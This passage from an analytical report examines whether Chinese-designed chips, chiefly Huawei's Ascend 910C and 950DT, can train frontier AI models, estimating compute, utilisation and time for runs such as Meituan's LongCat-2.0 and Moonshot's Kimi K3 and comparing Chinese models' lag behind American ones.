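Speed is the harder problem, because a new model design often needs kernels that nobody has yet optimised for Ascend, so the run works but is slow. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, but expects it to improve as Chinese laboratories run more demanding work on it and report the faults they find.

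### The record so far

| Model | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips | Reported utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra, dense version | training run | 8,192 Ascends | over 50% |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra, mixture-of-experts version | training run | about 6,000 Ascends | about 30%, later about 41% |
| DeepSeek R2 | attempted training, abandoned | not public | not public |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | an unspecified part of training | not public | not public |
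| DeepSeek V4-Pro | post-training by other organisations | about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 34% |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | all training | over 50,000, make not named | over 30% |

The mixture-of-experts version of Pangu Ultra is the usual source for the claim that Ascend chips reach 30 per cent utilisation. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham use the figure in their estimates of other runs. Huawei has also reported about 41 per cent for a later set-up of that version and over 50 per cent for the dense version. The dense version uses all its parameters for every token, so it has no expert traffic. Huawei designed the chips, wrote CANN and tuned the runs, so an outside laboratory should expect to do worse at first.

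DeepSeek is one of China's best AI laboratories, but according to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run for R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Without a public technical account, it is impossible to tell whether the links between chips, the software or the chips themselves were to blame.

### What trained DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and news reports disagreed about which chips it was trained on. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascends to train the model. Tom's Hardware stated outright that V4 was trained on Ascends and so avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely. Baptista reported more cautiously for Reuters that Huawei had said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and that DeepSeek had not said whether it used Nvidia chips.

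Reuters also reported that a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, though Reuters could not learn how the official got this information. Other reports alleged that the chips were thousands of smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that "such smuggling seems farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie.

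The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, offers better evidence than any of these statements. It describes how DeepSeek made training reproducible by rewriting the kernels that compute the adjustments to the weights, and it explains these changes in terms of "SMs", or streaming multiprocessors, the building blocks of an Nvidia chip. The training framework builds on the one for V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek also tested its method of hiding expert traffic on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and measured inference speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times, but it published only the CUDA version.

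DeepSeek therefore seems to have written its main training software for Nvidia chips and probably pre-trained V4 on them. The report doesn't identify the Nvidia chips or rule out the use of Ascend chips in later stages.

In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that these could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training. In theory, 16,000 Huawei 910Cs running without interruptions at 30 per cent utilisation could also pre-train V4-Pro in about a month, if the model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. The number of chips therefore neither proves nor rules out that DeepSeek pre-trained the model on them.

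### Post-training V4-Pro on the 910C

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained V4-Pro, updating all 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). A month later the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on what is probably the same project. The report is especially useful because it explains how the training time was spent.

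The team began with an open-source recipe that reached only 11.67 per cent utilisation. Communication took up 52.2 per cent of the working time of the chips:

| Traffic | Share of communication time |
|---|---|
| Combining results in tensor and data parallelism | 48.4% |
| Passing data between pipeline stages | 36.7% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% |

The small share for expert traffic agrees with the calculation from DeepSeek's formula. Much of the other traffic resulted from limited memory. Each of the two dies in a 910C has its own 64 GB, and the simplest way to fit the model was to split each layer between four devices, which then had to keep combining their results. The team split the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, between only two devices and did not split individual experts. It also moved some of the data that training needs only once per step into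 the host computers' memory, and scheduled the transfers to overlap with the arithmetic.

The team could not use the pipeline schedule that DeepSeek had developed to hide expert traffic. The schedule keeps two pieces of the model on each device, and the devices were already using 52 to 55 GB of their 64 GB of memory.

The other losses came from kernels. Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix unit busy about 90 per cent of the time. But V4's sparse attention, which saves work by looking at only selected earlier tokens, ran inefficiently because the chip spent its time fetching scattered data. Sparse attention took about a quarter of all computing time. The team built an AI agent to rewrite such kernels and merged many small operations into larger ones. All these changes raised utilisation to 34.22 per cent.

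Software changes alone made the same hardware almost three times as productive. This is encouraging for Huawei's customers, but a laboratory that designs a new attention mechanism may have to repeat much of the work. The run was also far easier to keep going than a frontier run, because a cluster of 1,000 chips has one fiftieth as many failures as a cluster of 50,000.

### Whether 30 per cent is low

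Utilisation of 30 to 34 per cent is not poor by the standards of Nvidia clusters, since the Beam run reached only 21 per cent. But Beam's 21 per cent is a share of a much higher peak:

*Beam: 0.21 × 2.25 PFLOPS ≈ 0.47 PFLOPS per B300*

*V4-Pro post-training: 0.342 × 0.8 PFLOPS ≈ 0.27 PFLOPS per 910C*

Each B300 still did 1.7 times as much work, although its rated performance is 2.8 times as high. A single pair of runs with different models can't establish a general ratio. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate a much wider gap, with a GB300 (a B300 in Nvidia's own rack) delivering eight to ten times the training performance of a 910C or 950DT. They put the gap in raw arithmetic at about five times, so their estimate implies that Nvidia clusters turn up to twice as large a share of their peak performance into useful training as Huawei clusters do. Some Nvidia clusters do have that advantage,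 but Beam's did not.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released on 30 June 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that a large pre-training run can succeed on Chinese hardware. The *LongCat-2.0* model card gives 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. It describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work). A company statement said there were 50,000 chips and that they were domestic, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

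The usual estimate of training compute multiplies the active parameters by the tokens and by six, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token:

*6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP*

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would give 33 times as much.

Meituan did not name the chip, but it said that each one had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that the chip was the 64 GB Ascend 910B or something similar, because the 910C has 128 GB. But software treats a 910C as two devices. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with Ascend chips, describes a package with two dies and 64 GB for each, and Sun and colleagues ran 384 physical cards as 768 devices. If Meituan also counted memory per device, its description fits the 910C too.

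The cluster most likely uses 910Cs, though neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it. Meituan's superpods contain up to 48 machines, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account. With eight 910Cs in each machine, 48 machines hold 384 chips, the same number as one CloudMatrix 384. Tabbit also reports that Meituan's acknowledgements mention HCCL, Huawei's communication library.

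It is also unclear what Meituan counted as a chip. According to the model card, pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, 50,000 accelerators would have needed at least 40 days, which is consistent with Tabbit's "more than a month". The next table tests three readings, assuming 30 per cent utilisation.

| What the 50,000 were | H100-equivalents | Days needed without interruptions | Productive share of a 40-day run |
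|---|---|---|---|
| 910Bs | 18,000 | 22 | 56% |
| Single dies in 25,000 910Cs | 20,000 | 19 | 49% |
| Complete 910Cs | 40,000 | 10 | 24% |

The first two readings imply productive time of between 40 and 75 per cent, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider plausible. Under the third, the cluster would have lost three quarters of its time or run far below 30 per cent utilisation. Meituan probably counted dies, so its cluster may have contained only about 25,000 complete 910Cs.

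Even on the first two readings, the cluster was productive only about half the time, whereas Meituan's earlier run was available over 98 per cent of the time. Some of the accelerator-days may have gone into tests or restarts, and utilisation may have been below 30 per cent for long periods. The figure of over 30 per cent comes from a Chinese article, which xyzlabs summarises in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, not from the model card.

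Meituan says it never had to return the run to an earlier state because of a fault in the training itself, and never saw a jump in the error rate that it could not correct. Its engineers made calculations exactly repeatable, checked for accidentally flipped bits, and wrote software that finds faulty links and redirects traffic around them. According to the technology site i-SCOOP, they also divided the work in a sixth way to spread a 135-billion-parameter table of common word sequences over many chips. Using superpods raised training speed by about 30 per cent.

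Two other claims are that daily failures fell by more than 70 per cent and that utilisation rose 1.5-fold. Both are hard to use because neither has a published starting point. Failures could have fallen from 100 a day to 25, or from 20 to five. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham credit the improvements to Huawei, whereas xyzlabs credits Meituan.

LongCat-2.0 is a capable model but not a leading one. In Meituan's own tests, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, just ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6 but well behind Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9, compared with 94.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that independent tests place it lower, around Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Before its release, an anonymous version was among the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter, but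 it was free, so its popularity is weak evidence of quality.

A model's scores also depend on its data and design, so LongCat's ranking can't be blamed on the chips. But the completed run shows that tens of thousands of Chinese-designed devices can carry out about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training. Many 910Cs contain logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the run doesn't show that Chinese factories could supply these devices.

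### Smaller and later cases

In January 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, unveiled an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips, according to TechCentral.ie. *Intern Lumina U2* followed in October and was trained, tested and run entirely on Ascend. Both are signs that more developers can work with CANN. But image models generally need far less computing power than frontier language models, so training them is a much easier test of links and fault recovery.

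In September, Sun and colleagues measured how fast one full supernode could train a language model with 505 billion parameters, but they did not complete a training run. The supernode processed 421,000 tokens per second, and exchanging parameters and their updates between devices took only 2.9 per cent of each step. At that rate, one supernode would need more than two and a half years to process 35 trillion tokens. They also compared the training error with that of an established system over 1,000 steps and found almost no difference, which makes hidden arithmetic faults less likely.

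### A checklist for the next announcement

- Find out which stage ran on Chinese chips. Only pre-training from random weights on the full set of tokens is comparable to LongCat-2.0. "Adapted for", "supported on" and "part of the training" all describe less.
- Check who made the claim. The developer knows what it ran, while a chipmaker or a local government has a product or a region to promote. For V4, the boldest claims came from news reports that went further than Huawei's statement.
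- Calculate the compute from active parameters and tokens. A headline figure for total parameters can exaggerate it more than thirtyfold.
- Ask whether a "chip" is a package or a die. For the 910C, the answer changes the size of the cluster by a factor of two.
- Divide the compute by the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run. For a mixture-of-experts model, a result well above the 41 per cent that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra needs an explanation. A result below 10 per cent suggests long interruptions, poor software or a wrong chip count.
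- Look for the number format and time period behind any utilisation figure, and for a starting point behind any claimed improvement.
- See whether the developer reports failures, restarts and lost time. "No rollbacks" is compatible with a cluster that stood still for half the run.
- Establish where the logic dies and memory came from. A run on 910Cs with foreign parts is evidence about Huawei's engineering, and a run on 950DTs with CXMT memory would also be evidence about Chinese manufacturing.
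- Wait for independent tests of the model, preferably with public weights.
- Watch what the laboratory uses next. A developer that can still get Nvidia chips but pre-trains its next flagship model on Ascend has given stronger evidence than any press release.

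## Working out whether a frontier training run fits the supply

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows that Chinese-designed chips can complete a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Whether they can also train a frontier model depends on how much computing the model needs and how long the available chips would take to do it. Two formulas give rough answers:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

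*time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × share of time running)*

The six is the number of operations per active parameter for each token. Reading the token takes two, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. The first formula leaves out attention and the routing of tokens to experts, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham trust its results only to an order of magnitude.

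In the second formula, utilisation covers only the time when the run is making progress, and the share of time running accounts for failures and restarts. If a developer's reported utilisation already includes this lost time, as some do, the share of time running should be 1.

### From parameters to days

The first formula is the source of the figure of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for LongCat-2.0. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a much stronger model. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion, as for LongCat:

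*6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP*

They publish a figure of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 10 per cent more, without explaining the difference. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of tokens, since a run on 70 trillion tokens would need twice as much computing. The calculations below use the published figure.

Suppose a laboratory tried to repeat the K3 run on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, each with a peak speed of 0.5 PFLOPS, at 30 per cent utilisation and with the run making progress 75 per cent of the time:

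*50,000 × 0.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.30 × 0.75 ≈ 5.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second*

*2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (5.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>) ≈ 4.3 million seconds ≈ 49 days*

The 0.5 PFLOPS speed is half the chip's FP8 rating, so it is presumably the speed for training in a 16-bit format. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Days |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| 25,000 chips | 99 |
| 100,000 chips | 25 |
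| Training in FP8, at 1 PFLOPS | 25 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 74 |
| Utilisation of 40% | 37 |
| Running 40% of the time | 93 |
| Running 98% of the time | 38 |
| 20 trillion tokens | 28 |
| 70 trillion tokens | 99 |

Errors in these inputs multiply. With 70 trillion tokens, 20 per cent utilisation and a run that makes progress only 40 per cent of the time, the same cluster would need about nine months. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham vary only utilisation and lost time, and get 33 to 146 days.

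Their central case is fairly optimistic about lost time. The most likely readings of Meituan's figures imply that the LongCat cluster was productive only about half the time, and at that rate the K3 run would take 74 days. Training in FP8, as DeepSeek already does, could more than make up for the lost time. But a chip that calculates twice as fast also needs its data twice as fast, so utilisation would probably fall.

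Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do the same run in about five days. If the GB300s trained in a 16-bit format and also turned 22.5 per cent of their peak speed into training (30 per cent of 75 per cent), they would take about 11 days. About half of Nvidia's tenfold advantage in this comparison therefore comes from assuming that its clusters waste less time. That assumption may well be right, but the Beam run on Nvidia's B300s reached only 21 per cent utilisation even when everything worked.

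Fifty thousand chips are about a sixth of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. That estimate looks too high, but even if Huawei made only half as many, one run of K3's size would use a third of them for about seven weeks.

### What the final run leaves out

Before the final run, developers spend months testing designs and data on smaller models and training some models they never release. They then post-train the finished model. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's computing.

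Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured final runs' share of this spending at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year, and Z.ai $216 million.

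| Basis for the share | Final runs' share of R&D computing | 950DTs needed for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 30,000 |
| Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's upper figure | 20% | 34,000 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 55,000 |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 70,000 |

The last column divides the 49-day run on 50,000 chips by each share and spreads the result over a year. A whole K3-scale programme would occupy 9 to 22 per cent of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham reach a similar answer of 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year.

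Denain and Wu measured spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher than its share of the spending. Spending is still the better guide to how many chips are needed, because no one else can use a chip that sits idle between experiments. The column may be slightly too low, since Denain and Wu include post-training in the final run, while the 49 days cover only pre-training.

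A laboratory behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders. MiniMax's high share fits this theory, but Z.ai's doesn't. Most of the difference between them comes from MiniMax's video models, without which its share would be about 12 per cent. Data from three companies is not enough to show whether the theory is right.

Laboratories can also run experiments on domestic chips other than Ascends. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Iluvatar had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. These chips have their own software and number formats, so a laboratory can't easily join them to a Huawei cluster for one synchronised run. But they can handle small experiments, tests and some fine-tuning, which leaves more Ascends for the final run.

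A laboratory with few chips can also postpone its next large pre-training run by improving an existing model with more post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October, by giving K3 more post-training. DeepSeek did the same with V4-Flash in July, and said the result substantially outperformed the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests.

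### Chips that go to inference

On the assumptions above, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia could repeat K3's pre-training in about 15 days. But DeepSeek wants them for inference and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

The site is still at the planning stage, and its schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. The 160,000 chips would be only part of it, since DeepSeek is aiming for gigawatt-scale power consumption. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put the power draw of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems at 23 megawatts for 16,000 chips, which suggests that the first 160,000 would draw roughly a quarter of a gigawatt.

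A laboratory that is short of chips still puts many of them into inference because serving a popular model can soon take as much arithmetic as pre-training it. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so a model pre-trained on 35 trillion tokens reaches that point after processing 105 trillion tokens for users. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate the demand for DeepSeek's models at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chat service. At that rate, inference would match pre-training after 11 to 35 days. The actual time is longer, because many of those tokens are earlier parts of conversations that the system has stored and doesn't need to process again.

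Moonshot has faced the same competition for chips. It had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's release because it lacked computing power, according to genaiassembling in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Subscriptions fund future training, but serving subscribers uses chips that could be used for training.

Ascends used for inference can still help training indirectly. By 2025, ByteDance and Tencent had said they would run their models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, as Blablová and Rahman noted. If DeepSeek's new site takes over work that Nvidia chips do now, it will free those chips for the next pre-training run. The 950DT suits inference because its memory is relatively fast. The benefit to training lasts only as long as user demand grows more slowly than the supply of Ascends.

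### The largest American runs

The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for several models, together with the two Chinese runs worked out above. The last two columns assume 950DTs at 30 per cent utilisation and 75 per cent running time.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Days on 50,000 950DTs | 950DTs for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 43 | 24,000 |
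| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 720 | 400,000 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,030 | 570,000 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 136 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 31 | 17,000 |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 21 | 11,000 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 49 | 27,000 |

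Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Its totals may also include post-training, which the estimates for LongCat and K3 leave out. But a twentyfold gap between Grok 4 and K3 is too large for either problem to explain.

The gap has probably grown since. If the largest training run has kept growing 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it reached about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by December 2026. That would take 50,000 950DTs more than 20 years. This extrapolation is uncertain, partly because OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 used far less computing than Grok 3 had six months earlier.

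American clusters are also much larger. xAI's Colossus had the computing power of about 290,000 H100s in late 2025, over three times that of DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascends. If Colossus trained at the same 22.5 per cent of its peak speed, it could do about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It could repeat K3's pre-training in four or five days.

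In 2025, Blablová and Rahman expressed doubts about training leading models on domestic chips. Those doubts still hold for a run the size of Grok 4's, which would need 570,000 950DTs for three months, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of the 2026 output. The supply is large enough for a run the size of K3's, if one laboratory gets enough of it.

Whether the supply is enough for a frontier run depends on what counts as one. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and many people have used that number to define the frontier. K3 used about a quarter as much. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it is among the ten with the most training compute when it is released. That threshold rises as training runs grow, but it measures training compute rather than how good the model is.

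If a Chinese lab increased the compute of its training runs 4.2-fold a year from K3's size, its mid-2027 run would need about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That run would take three and a half months on 100,000 950DTs. The next year's run would take the same cluster over 14 months. Domestic chips could therefore support one more generation fairly comfortably, but the generation after that would require several hundred thousand chips or a much better one.

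### How far Chinese models trail

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Every top-scoring model since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. According to Epoch AI, in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were four months or eight points behind closed ones. Most of these open-weight models were Chinese.

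A four-month lag and an eight-point gap do not quite match. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take about seven months. But the top score rises in jumps, so a model released just before a jump can be only a few months behind an older leader and many points behind the newest one.

Government tests give similar or slightly longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested only skills for attacking computer systems and found that V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It was somewhat wider on long,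 multi-step exercises than on narrow tasks.

K3 then did unusually badly in a joint test by the two institutes, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The result comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks that each require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. If each task counts only as passed or failed, chance could move K3's score by about 14 points either way, much less than the 44-point gap.

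K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, did much better on broader tests. K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding in rankings by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index of ten tests in October (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at the time, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra and two other American flagships scored 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

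By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported only 46 to 47 points for K3.1 Pro on the same index, 11 to 12 behind the leading closed models. A revision of the index most likely explains the lower score. It could also explain the wider gap, or the gap could reflect newer American models. The near-tie in October is therefore weak evidence on its own that China has caught up.

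Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. It also warned that benchmarks were falling behind the models and becoming less reliable. When many models score near the maximum on a test, their scores can hide a real difference between them. The harder government tests show such differences better, but those with the widest gaps cover only one skill. The evidence best supports a lag of four to eight months in general ability, though K3.1 Pro may have been closer than that in October.

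### How much of the lag comes from computing power

Measured by training compute alone, the lag would be far longer. K3 used only slightly more compute than GPT-4 had 40 months earlier. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because OpenAI trained it efficiently. K3 came out 11 months after GPT-5 and used about a third as much compute. If the compute for training runs like GPT-5's also grows 4.2-fold a year, K3 was about 20 months behind. Other advantages must therefore have made up for at least a year of that gap.

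Epoch AI's figures include many cases where less computing produced a better model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index after about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training. Grok 3, nine months older, scored 139 with over 80 times as much. Among American models, GPT-5 scored 150 with roughly an eighth of the computing used for Grok 4, which scored 147.

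K3's design is part of the explanation. The model sends each token through 16 of its 896 specialised experts. If it used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, the same training would take about 27 times as much computing, more than was used to train Grok 4. The real saving is smaller, because a model without experts could match K3 with fewer parameters. Moonshot AI says that its changes to the architecture, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. A 2.5-fold gain offsets about eight months of growth in the computing used for frontier training.

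American laboratories are also becoming more efficient, so Chinese developers narrow the gap only through gains that the Americans lack. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report on K3 along with the weights, and its rivals can copy what works. Closed laboratories reveal much less about their methods. Efficient design explains why Chinese developers can build strong models with so little computing power, but it poorly explains why they stay close to competitors who can use the same ideas on many more chips.

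Distillation fits that pattern better, because it lets a follower benefit from whatever the leader has just achieved. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers, partly to offset the chip controls. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had.

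At 2,000 tokens each, thirteen million exchanges would amount to 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of LongCat's training data. Distillation therefore can't replace a large pre-training run. It helps in post-training, where a small number of good examples can change a model a lot, and it spares a laboratory some of the experiments that the leading laboratory had to run.

Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is one reason K3 did poorly at writing attacks. This is plausible, since American developers train their models to refuse many such requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. But Moonshot may have spent less on training for this skill.

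American companies have begun to block distillation of their models. Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The Business Times reports that these efforts have already slowed Chinese development, including work on GLM-5.5. If better safeguards can help delay a flagship model, distillation was helping to keep Chinese laboratories close to the frontier, along with computing power.

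A lag of several months can have causes other than a shortage of chips. According to EconoTimes, Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 on a separate index of progress, although no export control limits what Amazon can buy. K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of another American model. Any follower needs time to learn what the leader did and train its own model, which could account for much of a lag of four to eight months.

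The strongest evidence that computing power still matters comes from the laboratories. In the leaked meeting with investors, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly said the company's 16,000 Huawei accelerators were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the Huawei chips were 950DTs, a K3-scale pre-training run would occupy all of them for five months. Liang was speaking in private, so he had less reason than usual to exaggerate for Washington or Beijing, though he was also raising money. Tencent's public complaint about the November rule on rented chips also suggests that computing power still matters.

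Moonshot expects that its release interval would at least double without rented chips, which allows a rough estimate of how much further behind the frontier it would fall. Suppose each new model comes out six months behind the frontier. With a release every six months, the lag grows to 12 months before the next model arrives and averages nine. With a release every 12 months, it grows to 18 and averages 12. Losing half or more of its training compute would therefore put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, provided each model still came out as close to the frontier as before. Further post-training of the old model, as with K3.1 Pro, would make up part of that difference.

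## Counting the organisations that can produce frontier weights

A development programme on the scale of Kimi K3's would occupy 30,000 to 70,000 Ascend 950DTs for a year, so Huawei's output could support more than one such programme. A frontier-weight producer is an organisation that can train a frontier model from scratch, which excludes companies that only adapt or host another developer's model. The number of producers matters because each one decides whether anyone else gets its weights.

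### What "frontier" means for the count

Under the strictest test, a developer counts only if its best model scores about as high as the leading one, and the results change from month to month. On Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, only Anthropic was within two points of the top score. Moonshot was within three points and OpenAI within five. By early December, Moonshot was more than five points behind the leader.

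Under a looser test, every organisation within six months of the best model counts. Chinese models trail by about four to eight months, so the cut-off falls in the middle of their range. Moonshot probably passes. DeepSeek and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) are borderline, and a nine-month cut-off would include both. Amazon's Ergo trails by 177 days, so it passes by less than a week.

The third option is a fixed danger threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Because the threshold doesn't change as training gets cheaper, more developers cross it over time. GPT-5 led the field in August 2025, and within a year DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had all published the weights of models that were about as strong or stronger.

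The table assumes that the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling 2.5-fold a year, the gain Moonshot reported from K2 to K3, and that the first model to cross a threshold needs a training run the size of Grok 4's. It also uses the same assumptions about utilisation and lost time as the earlier estimates for the 950DT, and Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would make 320,000 of these chips in 2026.

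| Years after the first crossing | FLOP needed | 950DTs for a 90-day run | Runs that 320,000 950DTs could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 570,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 230,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 91,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 37,000 | 8 |

The last column rises from zero to eight even if Huawei makes no more chips. A fixed threshold is the most useful test for decisions about dangerous weights, because a model does not become safer when a better one appears.

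### The candidates

The strongest Chinese start-ups publish their main models, while the large internet companies publish only some of theirs. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have both closed and open-weight models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

| Developer | Recent model | Known hardware | Weights |
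|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Nvidia chips, many of them rented abroad | K3 public |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (April 2026), V4-Flash (updated in July) | Nvidia chips for the main runs, about 16,000 Huawei chips | V4 public |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Huawei chips for an image model | GLM-5.3 public |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Nvidia chips at home and abroad, chips from its own unit T-Head | mixed |
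| ByteDance | Doubao family | Nvidia chips at home and abroad, Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar chips | mixed |
| Tencent | Hunyuan family | Nvidia chips, some from Enflame | mixed |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | over 50,000 Chinese devices | earlier LongCat-Flash public |

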